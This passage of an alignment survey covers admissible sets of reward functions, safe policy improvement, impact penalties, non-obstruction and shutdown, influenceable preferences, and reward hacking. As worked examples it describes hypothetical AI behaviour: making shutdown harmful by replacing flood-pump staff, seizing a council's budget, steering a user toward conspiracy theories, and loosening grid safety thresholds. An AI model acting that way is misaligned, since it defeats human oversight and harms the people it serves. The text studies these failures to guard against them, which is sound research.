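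They compared the methods in a simulated kitchen. The robot has flour, which it can turn into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast, and none of these steps is reversible. To protect its options, the robot subtracts a penalty from an action if it would make the remaining reward functions harder to satisfy. One source gives cake 3 points and toast nothing, the other does the reverse, and both give pasta 1 point:

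| Way of combining the sources | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Add the two reward functions | Makes cake or toast |
| Multitask Inverse Reward Design | Makes dough, giving up pasta |
| Broader variant | Keeps the flour |

The right behavior depends on how far the robot should trust its sources. If at least one of them is right about everything, pasta is never the best dish and dough is a sensible first step. If each has overrated one dish, pasta may be the best choice, and only the broader variant keeps it as an option. But under that variant, the robot has nothing to do until someone gives it more information.

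Too much uncertainty can keep a robot from acting even when its sources agree. In another test, both sources favored making another cake, one of them only weakly. A method that assumed random errors in every weight gave cake an average weight of about 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which implies about a 22 percent chance that cake is bad. The robot did not bake with this method, but it made the cake with all the others.

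Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how strongly one source favored cake while the other favored toast. Their two methods were the least likely to let the stronger preference completely override the weaker one, but they sometimes made the robot do nothing because the inference step had occasionally given dough a negative weight, although neither source penalized dough.

Using more sources of data can reduce uncertainty about the reward function if the sources leave different aspects of it undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) ranks sources by how much they leave undetermined, and this ranking is a partial order. If two sources are incomparable in this ranking, combining them always leaves less undetermined than either does alone. But most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar aspects undetermined, so the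 paper recommends collecting data from several environments.

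## 2016 to 2024: AI that acts only on improvements every utility function accepts

A cautious planner can reject any policy that scores lower than a default under at least one utility function in its set. This applies the town's test of unanimous improvement to an AI system. Between 2016 and 2024, AI researchers developed several versions of the test, which differ in what the utility functions represent and what counts as the default.

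### What the test guarantees

Suppose option x is at least as good as the default N under every utility function u in the admissible set. Give each function any weight w(u) that is zero or more. Multiplying both sides of an inequality by such a weight preserves it, so w(u) · u(x) ≥ w(u) · u(N) for every u. Adding up these inequalities gives:

sum of w(u) · u(x) ≥ sum of w(u) · u(N)

If x is no worse than N under every function, it is also no worse under every non-negative weighting of them. Conversely, if x is worse than N under even one function, it is worse under the weighting that ignores all the others. The test therefore passes exactly the options that are no worse than N under every weighting, and any more lenient test would lose this guarantee.

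With weight w on u1 and 1 − w on u2, plan C gains 2 − w points over N, D gains 3.5 − 3w, and E gains 1.5 − 1.3w. All three gains are positive for every w from 0 to 1, so the council can adopt any of these plans without knowing w. The guarantee holds even if an assistant searches a billion plans, because no plan that passes the test is worse than N under any weighting. A search for the highest weighted sum, by contrast, led to A or B.

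The guarantee covers only weightings of the functions in the set. It does not cover the flood reading, u3, or a resident who thinks new homes are bad and would give u1 a negative weight. It also assumes the scores are right, but a long search tends to find plans whose predicted scores are too high.

The guarantee can fail for gambles. A coin toss between A and B averages 6 on both functions, so it passes. But suppose a resident wants balance and scores each outcome by the lower of its two numbers. This resident gives N 4 points, A 0 and B 2, so the coin toss averages 1 point, which is worse than N. For a measure like this, which is not a weighted sum of the two functions, the guarantee holds only when the outcome is certain.

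The test also does not guarantee the best available plan. If the true weight on u1 is 0.3, a council that cautiously picks D instead of B loses 2.4 points.

### Improving on a policy already in use

A company that wants to replace its current policy with a computed one faces a similar problem, because it knows its own goal but has only a rough model of how customers or prices behave. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a new policy safe if it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the current one. Their set contains possible models of the world instead of utility functions. They look for the policy π that achieves

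max over π, min over ξ, of ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)

where ρ(π, ξ) is the total reward of policy π if model ξ is true, and π_B is the current policy, or baseline. Keeping the baseline gives exactly 0, so the result is never negative.

The two policies should be compared under the same model, but the standard test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. In one of their examples, the baseline ends with 10 or −10 points, depending on an uncertain event that affects both policies. The new policy corrects an unrelated mistake, so it ends with 11 or −9. It is 1 point better either way, but it fails the standard test, which compares −9 with 10. The baseline would fail the same test against itself. The town would make this error if it compared a plan's score on u1 with the default's score on u2.

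A second example shows that randomizing can help. One action gains 1 point over the baseline under the first model and nothing under the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an average gain of half a point under either model.

Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, and so is calculating a given policy's smallest gain over the baseline. That calculation requires finding a single model that is both bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. Uncertain rewards are easier to handle because a policy's value is linear in the reward function, so a linear program can find the smallest gain.

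Their practical method treats the baseline's consequences as known exactly, which is reasonable when the data come from running the baseline. They tested it on a simulated website and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. With little data, planning as if the model were correct could do much worse than the baseline. The new method followed the baseline where the model was poor, departed from it where the model was good, and did better in most cases.

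### When no complete ranking is acceptable

Petrik and colleagues assume a known goal. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some decisions no acceptable complete ranking exists. He starts from results in population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking satisfies all of the following conditions, given here in simplified form:

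1. Making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.
2. If a population has a well-off group and a large enough badly-off group, some equal population of the same size, with welfare only slightly above that of the badly-off group, is at least as good.
3. Of two equal populations of the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.
4. Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members have lives barely worth living.

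Four populations show the conflict. Suppose that W1 is the population described in condition 4, and that 200 million is "large enough" in condition 2.

| Population | Members | Total welfare (millions) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 million people at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| W2 | The same people at 101, and 200 million at 1 | 301 | 1.5 |
| W3 | 201 million at 2 | 402 | 2 |
| W4 | 201 million at 3 | 603 | 3 |

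The first three conditions imply that W2 is at least as good as W1, W3 is at least as good as W2, and W4 is better than W3. The fourth implies that W1 is at least as good as W4, which makes the ranking circular.

A partial order can avoid the circle by leaving comparisons open, and Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two open. If only the comparison between W1 and W4 were open, the other three would still imply, by transitivity, that W4 is better than W1. That would settle the comparison and violate condition 4. The same reasoning applies to any other single comparison. Two open comparisons can be enough. For example, if total and average welfare form the admissible set, they agree that W3 is better than W2 and W4 is better than W3, but disagree about W1 against W2 and W1 against W4.

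Eckersley's alternative is to give every comparison a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that one future is better. This doesn't remove the conflict either. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition, so the conditions' chances of being violated add up to at least 1. In a circle of n conditions, at least one must therefore have a chance of 1/n or more of being violated, which is at least 25 percent for the four above.

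He doesn't think learning the ranking from human choices solves the problem, because people's choices reflect the same conflicts. He concludes that AI systems in high-stakes settings should not have a complete ranking as their objective. An agent torn between options could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to settle the choice, but he calls none of these ideal. Treating open comparisons as ties is the riskiest as a general policy, because C and a slightly better version of C would both tie with D, and so with each other, even though one is better.

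Eckersley ends with two conjectures. The *totalitarian convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, since others might get in the way. The *pluralistic non-convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so unless others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers analogies with human politics but no proof. The second conjecture is doubtful when an agent's utility functions disagree about ends but agree about means. For example, an assistant could raise its scores on both u1 and u2 by taking control of the council's budget, which would count as a unanimous improvement unless some function in the set valued the council's authority.

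### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, and colleagues proposed a method that discourages such moves without requiring a list of everything people value. *Attainable utility preservation*, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), gives an agent a main reward function, which may be wrong, and several auxiliary reward functions. For each auxiliary function i, Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could still achieve under i if it took action a in state s. The agent pays a penalty for changing these numbers relative to a baseline action a₀, usually doing nothing:

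reward − λ × (sum of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)|) / (sum of Q_i(s, a₀))

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the main reward is u1, and the auxiliary functions are u1 and u2. With the site untouched, the assistant could still reach 10 on u1 and 12 on u2. Plan A is permanent and fixes the scores at 10 and 0, so its penalty is 12/22 of λ. Plan E has no penalty if the town can undo it later. Before penalties, A scores 10 on u1 and E scores 4.2, so the assistant prefers A to E unless λ is above about 10.6.

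The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages acquiring control. Counting both helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that randomly generated auxiliary functions also produced cautious and effective behavior in small simulated worlds, although they contain no information about what the designer wants. This is probably because drastic actions, such as destroying an object or seizing resources, change what an agent can achieve under most goals.

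A designer therefore doesn't need to know people's values to use the method, but the protection is weaker than a veto. A high enough main reward outweighs any penalty, and the penalty measures what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, using statistical methods that limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

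### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner shifted his focus from the agent's abilities to people's. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals S if, for every goal in S, people who pursued that goal would do at least as well with the AI switched on as with it off. People can act differently depending on their goal, so the AI can meet this condition without knowing which goal they have. Suppose the council can build C or D by itself. An assistant that builds D whatever the council wants obstructs a council that puts homes first, because D scores 4.5 on u1 and C scores 5. An assistant that improves both designs and lets the council choose does not obstruct the council, whatever its goal.

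Turner saw this as the reason for wanting AI systems that people can correct or switch off. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) made the connection precise for an AI that a person can tell to shut down. In their terms, the AI is *obedient* if it shuts down whenever the person asks, and the person is *vigilant* if they ask whenever they can expect continuing to be worse than shutting down. Carey and Everitt proved that an AI is obedient and keeps the person vigilant exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behavior that leaves the person vigilant.

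Their version of non-obstruction compares continuing with shutting down after the AI has acted, so an AI can satisfy it by making shutdown harmful. For example, an assistant could replace the staff who run the town's flood pumps. Switching it off would then cause a flood, so a vigilant council would keep it on, and it would count as non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt therefore add *caution*, which requires that people can always switch the AI off without ending up below a neutral level of utility. Checking caution requires knowing what people value, which is a serious limitation because the safeguard is meant to protect against errors about values.

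Joe Collman, another AI safety researcher, objected to Turner's comparison with the AI switched off. Without this particular AI, people may not remain equally able to pursue all their goals, because they may become very good at optimizing and aim at a narrow goal by mistake. Suppose that without the assistant, the council would hastily build B, and most residents would realize only later that they wanted something more balanced. The default then scores 2 on u1 and 12 on u2, and a non-obstructive assistant has to protect the 12. It is not even allowed to warn the council if the warning would lead to a plan with 11.9 on u2 and much more on u1. Collman argued that an AI is risky if it prefers gaining 1 on one goal to losing 1 on that goal and gaining 10 on each of the others.

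Turner answered that people usually find reasonable ways to pursue whatever goal they have, so such narrow peaks should be less common than Collman expected. He also suggested using the present state of the world as the baseline, not a forecast in which some other AI causes a disaster. He intended non-obstruction as a way to understand what correction is good for, not as a rule to build into a machine. The two agreed that the strict version has a problem and that a small margin would fix the likely cases. For example, the AI might have to leave people able to achieve at least 98 percent of what they could have achieved on every goal. That would leave time to think, if delay reduces what they can achieve by less than 2 percent.

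### When the AI can change the functions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) applies unanimity to one person whose values change. It extends the Markov decision process to a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which each state of mind θ has its own reward function and the AI's actions can move the person from one state of mind to another.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob gives this −100 points in his natural state of mind, but 100 points once the AI has influenced him. If the AI scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points and leaving him alone is worth 0, so the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

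Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such an AI:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards changing the person, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards it even more, since earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in the person's first views |
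| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their values develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
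| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these resemble current practice. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come close to maximizing real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained on people's judgments of finished answers, which resembles maximizing final reward. Carroll and colleagues see flattery by chatbots as one result of this training.

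Under initial reward, the AI gains nothing by changing whose judgment counts, but a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how this objective can still fail. Derek wants above all to be a poet. If the AI encourages him, he becomes one and hates it, rating it −10 points per step. An AI that follows his initial wishes keeps him a poet anyway.

The last objective is their own proposal. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

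EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward judged from state of mind θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. This is the test of unanimous improvement, except that it also passes ties. *ParetoUD* then selects a policy that passes and that no other passing policy beats. In the town, it would leave C and D. Under the other seven objectives, the AI can end up doing worse than nothing by the standards of some state of mind.

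ParetoUD allows the AI to change people's values, provided every state of mind accepts the result as at least as good as inaction. For Bob, only inaction passes this test, because his natural self objects to any conspiracy theories. That seems right, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that looks good, as when a child hates piano lessons and is later glad of them. The mathematics doesn't distinguish the two cases, so ParetoUD forbids the lessons too.

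The set also includes the utility function of every state of mind the AI could bring about, so a more persuasive AI has more functions to satisfy. A version of Bob who would exist only if the AI misled him can veto actions that would help the real Bob. This makes the test stricter for the systems that pose the greatest risk of manipulation, but leaves them less room to be useful. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good in some domain, developers should reconsider whether to build the system. They also admit that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice.

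### How fast vetoes add up

A simple model shows how quickly an agent can freeze when a change must be an improvement under every utility function. Suppose there are k utility functions, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower each one, independently across functions and changes. A given change then raises all k with probability 2^−k. If the agent can choose among m changes, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 1 − (1 − 2^−k)^m.

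| Functions in the set | Chance that one change passes | Chance that any of 1,000 passes | Changes needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | Almost 100% | 22 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 62% | 710 |
| 15 | 0.003% | 3% | 22,700 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 727,000 |

Each added function doubles the number of changes the agent has to examine. An agent that can examine only a fixed number of changes therefore goes from almost never frozen to almost always frozen over a fairly narrow range of set sizes.

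### Ways to reduce freezing

The model exaggerates the problem because real utility functions are rarely independent. Residents who disagree about cottages and meadows, for example, all want the bridge to stay up. Suppose each function's gain from a change is a shared part plus a part of its own, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, so that any two functions' gains have a correlation of 0.5. A change passes if all k functions' own parts are greater than the negative of the shared part. The negative of the shared part has the same distribution as the own parts, so it is the smallest of these k + 1 numbers with probability 1/(k + 1). With 20 functions, one change in 21 passes instead of one in a million, so an agent with 1,000 options would typically find about 48 that pass.

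Utility functions can also be negatively correlated. If every gain on u1 is an equal loss on u2, no action improves both, however long the agent searches.

Bundling several changes into one proposal helps if the changes are good on average. If a change gains 0.2 points on average under each of 20 independent utility functions, with a standard deviation of 1, it has about a 1 in 55,000 chance of being an improvement under all 20. A bundle of 100 independent changes of this kind gains 20 points on average under each function, with a standard deviation of 10. The bundle has about a 98 percent chance of being an improvement under any one function and a 63 percent chance under all 20. If the average gain is zero, a bundle is no more likely to be accepted than a single change.

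Compensation bundles a plan with a benefit for those who would otherwise lose from it. Plan A gains 6 points on u1 and loses 4 on u2. If the developer also creates a nature reserve elsewhere that adds 4 points on u2 and doesn't change u1, the package scores 10 on u1 and 4 on u2. It passes because it keeps the gain of 6 on u1 and no longer loses anything on u2. Nobody needs an exchange rate between homes and land, because the reserve makes up the loss on u2 itself. The risk is that whoever assembles a bundle can use its surplus to hide a change that only they want.

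Another option is to tolerate small losses, as Collman and Turner suggested. Suppose there are 20 independent utility functions, gains follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent may make any change that lowers no function by more than 0.5. Each function stays within that limit for 69 percent of changes, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 changes passes for all 20 rises from 0.1 percent with no tolerance to 46 percent. A single change still cannot lower any weighted average of the functions by more than 0.5, but losses can accumulate over repeated decisions. An agent that may give up 2 percent of a function's value at each decision can halve it in 35 decisions. Measuring every loss from the original default, instead of from the latest state, prevents this.

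Lowering the default by half a standard deviation under every utility function allows the same actions as tolerating losses of that size. If the default for a surgical robot is to stop in the middle of an operation, even poor surgery counts as an improvement under every function. If the default is the work of a competent surgeon, the guarantee is much stronger, but fewer actions pass.

A default that heavily favors one utility function can also stop an agent from acting, as a signed contract for plan A does. If the council instead measures from the present state of the site, as Turner proposed for AI, C, D and E pass again, but residents who put homes first lose between 5 and 5.8 of the 10 points they would have had under the contract.

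## 2020 to 2025: What happens to values the admissible set leaves out

The town's admissible set still leaves out u3, the flood reading. With only u1 and u2 in the set, maximin picks plan C, which scores -20 on u3 because it removes the river wall.

Suppose a councillor remembers the last flood and adds u3. No plan is now a unanimous improvement, because N scores 5 on u3 and no other plan scores more than 3. The table compares the sets the council might have written down. The number after each plan is its score on the missing function.

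| Functions in the set | Unanimous improvements on N | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 and u2 | C, D, E | C (-20) | D (3) | B (3) |
| u1 and u3 | None | N (4) | A (0) | A (0) |
| u2 and u3 | None | N (4) | B (2) | B (2) |
| All three | None | N | D | B |

Adding u3 saves the river wall, but the town also loses D, which gains on both other functions and loses only 2 points on u3. Minimax regret still builds D, whose largest regret is still the 5.5 on u1, and maximality still permits C. With u1 and u2 alone, maximin is the rule that floods the town, even though it sounds the most cautious. The average picks B, which does tolerably well on u3, but only by luck, since no rule can take account of a function left out of the set.

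So a set that is too small allows harmful changes, and a set that is too large leaves the agent almost no changes it can make. Suppose that 20 functions matter in the earlier model of independent functions and random changes. If the council has written down ten, one change in 1,024 passes the test, and only one in 1,024 of those harms none of the ten missing functions. If it has written down 15, one change in 32,768 passes, and one in 32 of those is harmless. If it has written down all 20, every change that passes is harmless, but only about one in a million passes. The council may well prefer the set of ten, because the assistant keeps finding improvements and the scores it reports never fall.

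### Why a worst-case optimum drifts

Random changes are a generous assumption, because an optimizer does not pick its changes at random. Each plan can be drawn as a point on a map. Plans further east have more homes and less open land, and plans further north have the town spend more on flood defenses. The homes-first score rises towards the east and the open-land score rises towards the west. Both rise slightly towards the south, because money not spent on defenses pays for better cottages and more trees.

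Plotted over this map, the lower of the two scores has a ridge running north to south down the middle. The two scores are equal on the ridge, and a step east or west lowers one of them. The ridge rises gently to the south, so the best worst case lies at the southern edge of the map, where the town spends nothing on defenses. The test of unanimous improvement doesn't prevent this, because a move straight south raises both scores.

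The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose a plan has 100 features, each with a lowest and a highest possible value, and every utility function is a weighted sum of them. Maximin is then a linear program with 101 variables, the features and the worst score. Such a program always has a best solution at a corner, where at least 101 constraints hold exactly. If the set contains k utility functions, at most k of these constraints come from them, and the rest are limits on features, so at least 101 − k features are at their lowest or highest value. That is at least 99 features with two functions and at least 81 with 20.

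In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that when a single objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimizing it will often set the others to extreme values.

### Omitted attributes and shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), first presented in 2020. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and prefer more of each. The attributes compete for resources, so a state of the world is possible only if its total resource use stays within a limit. Designers give a robot a proxy that counts only some of these attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step towards the highest proxy score.

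If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

The argument carries over to an admissible set of any size if all its functions omit the same attribute. The agent can lower that attribute a little and spread the freed resources over everything the functions do count. This raises every score, including the worst, so the change is a unanimous improvement.

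Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the platform starts at 2, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 18, and the proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, optimizing the proxy leads to 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1. In their own calculation, utility rose at first and then fell, and the same eventual loss occurred whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

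They also prove that the loss can exceed any limit under two conditions. First, any change to the world, if continued far enough, must either become impossible or push utility below any given level. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, if every attribute has diminishing returns, so that additional ad revenue brings less and less utility for the resources it uses.

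Neth finds these conditions too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose there are two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and a state is possible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Optimizing the proxy leads to x = 4.25 (approximately) and y = 0. This lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point is x = 3 and y = 3, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if the starting point is x = 2 and y = 2. The condition on utility and resources holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish cases where optimizing a proxy does harm from cases where it helps. It also fails for any utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can do harm there too.

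Neth's replacement condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Fully optimizing the proxy then always leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition needs only a ranking of states, which may be incomplete, so it still makes sense for people with preference gaps. The town meets it if every plan that removes all flood protection is worse than N.

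### Limited impact and regular updates

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose limiting the robot's impact as one remedy. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. But the robot would then have to protect many attributes that nobody has written down.

They also consider letting people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This does not help if the robot may do anything that raises the proxy, because it could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next update. The response with the best worst case is to switch the robot off at once, which is freezing again. Updates become useful if the robot never wastes resources, so that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. People can then name the attributes that currently bring the most utility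 for the resources they use, let the robot work for a short time, and name new ones as the ranking changes. Every round brings a gain if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with the updates.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the proxy counts the attributes with the highest and lowest return, and the robot keeps the others fixed. On the platform that starts at 2, 4, 6 and 6, the first round trades diversity for ad revenue until both are 4.9, for a total of 19.8. The second trades well-being for engagement until both are 5.1, which brings the total within 0.01 of the maximum. But someone has to know what well-being is worth at every step, and the designers found well-being the hardest attribute to measure.

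Including every attribute in an objective is not enough if the objective trades them off wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies proxies that count everything people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do. Optimizing such a proxy leads to a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls, but for any such state, some proxy ranks it highest. A restaurant program that values both meals served and customer satisfaction may therefore sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

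An admissible set with one utility function for each attribute works well against this failure, because testing for unanimous improvement requires no exchange rates between attributes. But it does not make up for leaving out an attribute.

### Reward functions that never come apart

Leaving out a function does no harm if it never disagrees with those in the set. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when two reward functions never disagree. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

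In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the first set's true reward is at least as high. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth 2 points.

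The safe proxy becomes unsafe if the robot is allowed to act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on both functions. Cleaning the kitchen for certain, and the bedroom with 90 percent probability, earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If every randomized policy is available, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's value is linear in its occupancy frequencies, and small changes to a randomized policy can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Unless one function is constant or both rise in exactly the same directions, some change raises one and lowers the other. The same holds for policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, because small changes in every direction remain possible among them.

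The same geometry applies to a whole set of reward functions. Suppose the agent may move between any two randomized policies whenever no function in the set falls. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, a missing reward function is then guaranteed not to fall exactly when it is a weighted sum of the functions in the set, with no negative weights, plus a constant. Any other missing function falls in at least one permitted move.

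When the list of policies is finite, there are unhackable pairs of reward functions in which neither function is constant and the two are not equivalent. Skalse and colleagues showed this by gradually changing one reward function until it first ties two policies that it used to rank. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition the theorem needs, which is that the policies' occupancy frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, a second reward function can only rise with the first, fall as the first rises, or stay constant. The town's six plans form a finite list, but u3 is hackable with both u1 and u2, because they rank C above N and u3 ranks N above C.

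Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if no optimizer would ever find the policies that the two rank in opposite orders. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would undervalue doing so. They recommend using learned reward functions to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it.

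### Averaging over what people might care about

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that ordinary expected utility can cope with missing values if the agent takes account of what it does not know. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he imagines an agent that knows five variables people care about. It also knows that they care about 100 of another 1,000, but not which ones. The agent has 1,000 units to invest, and a variable's value is the square root of the investment in it, so returns diminish. What the agent does depends on how much of this knowledge its objective contains:

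| Objective | Value of each known variable | Value of each of the other 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five known variables | 14.1 | 0 |
| Expected mean of all 105 that matter | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 that matter | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first row is a Goodhart failure. The second avoids the worst of it only because returns diminish. With constant returns, the agent would again put everything into the five variables it was sure of. Armstrong then made some of the other variables 40 times as hard to raise. An agent that maximized the expected mean almost ignored these, although people probably cared about some of them. An agent that maximized the expected minimum could not ignore them, because with 40 such variables the chance that people care about none of them is only about 1 percent. It therefore raises all 1,005 variables to about 0.62.

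Armstrong's third objective is a single utility function, but it behaves much like maximin over 1,005 functions that each count one variable. His argument therefore supports worst-case caution more than averaging. The objective also shares a weakness with any admissible set, because it assumes the agent starts with a complete list of variables. Armstrong raised this problem, along with the possibility that the agent doesn't know whether people want a variable to be high or low.

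Commenters added that real variables affect one another, that other people may exploit a system's known targets, and that the relationship between a measure and a goal can change once someone optimizes the measure. Armstrong replied to the last point that an agent will optimize more cautiously if it expects such changes and includes them in its utility function. Another commenter doubted that any agent could do the computation with as many variables as people care about.

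In an October 2019 post, *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asked how far an agent could get with less information. Suppose it has a proxy V and knows only that the true utility function U differs from V. If errors in opposite directions are equally likely, they cancel, and the agent maximizes V. But someone who fears a Goodhart failure also believes that the policy that is best for V is worse than the default under U. This belief rules out every candidate for U under which that policy is better than the default, and the average of the remaining candidates is no longer V. If the town's proxy is u1, the belief rules out every reading that ranks A above N.

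One commenter replied that this is too little information, because an agent with many options can find another policy that the restriction doesn't cover and that does nearly as well on V. For example, a developer could submit plan A with a different parking lot.

Averaging and worst-case choice (maximin) fail in different ways when the set is wrong. If the flood reading is missing, neither rule takes it into account. If the set contains an absurd reading, such as one that gives N 4 points and every other plan 0, maximin stays with N however implausible that reading is, while averaging counts it only in proportion to its weight. If the flood reading is present but seems unlikely, averaging can still reject C, because C is 1.5 points better than N on the average of u1 and u2 but 25 points worse on u3. The average ranks N above C once u3 has more than 5.7 percent of the weight. But that calculation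 requires probabilities and a common unit, and the town has neither.

### Where optimization turns harmful

An agent could also stop optimizing before the proxy fails, if it knew when that would be. Another reply to Armstrong's post gives an example in which true utility is x + 2y and the optimizer knows only about x. Both draw on a shared pool of 20 units. At the start, x is 2 and y is 10, so utility is 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the pool and brings utility to 30. Each further unit of x then takes one from y, so utility falls back to 22 at x = 18 and to 20 at x = 20. If the pool held only 12 units, optimization would do harm from the first step, and if it were unlimited, optimization would never do harm. An agent that sees only x rising cannot tell these cases apart.

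*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that, for AI systems in general, developers would have to measure the goal itself to find out whether a proxy's extreme errors are common enough to make optimization harmful, but measuring the goal is what they needed the proxy for. Training also adds errors because models have limited capacity, learn from limited data and stop short of the best solution, so even a correct admissible set might reach the agent in a distorted form.

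The paper concludes that developers need to limit optimization, for example by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. However, the results on extreme errors hold only for particular families of probability distributions, and developers who cannot locate the turning point will also struggle to judge how large a margin is enough.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from policies chosen without any knowledge of the world or the designer's goals, which they consider useless but harmless. They prove that, under a mild condition, a crude proxy with very little information about the goals can improve on these policies, as long as it pulls the agent away from them only weakly. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem does not specify how weak the pull should be.

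Marklund and colleagues also give a lower bound on the information a proxy must contain if an agent is to optimize it without limit and stay safe. The bound is D/p, where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If p is one in a million and D is 2.3 bits, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is a small file. They expect a realistic coding agent to need far more. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

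The basic proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But someone who knows that floods are bad does not need to judge each flood separately. A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of groups would still be enormous.

One of their examples is a program that runs a power grid and tries to minimize outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which risks a catastrophic blackout. Designers can rule out a failure once they have thought of it, as the council can by adding u3, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A set of reward functions does better than one only if its members fail in different situations. Researchers have since tested this with learned reward functions.

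The bound applies to an agent that maximizes a single reward function with no default. Under Marklund and colleagues' assumptions, an agent that does nothing is safe, and a designer can make doing nothing the default without listing any failures.

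## 2023 to 2026: Experiments with sets of learned reward functions

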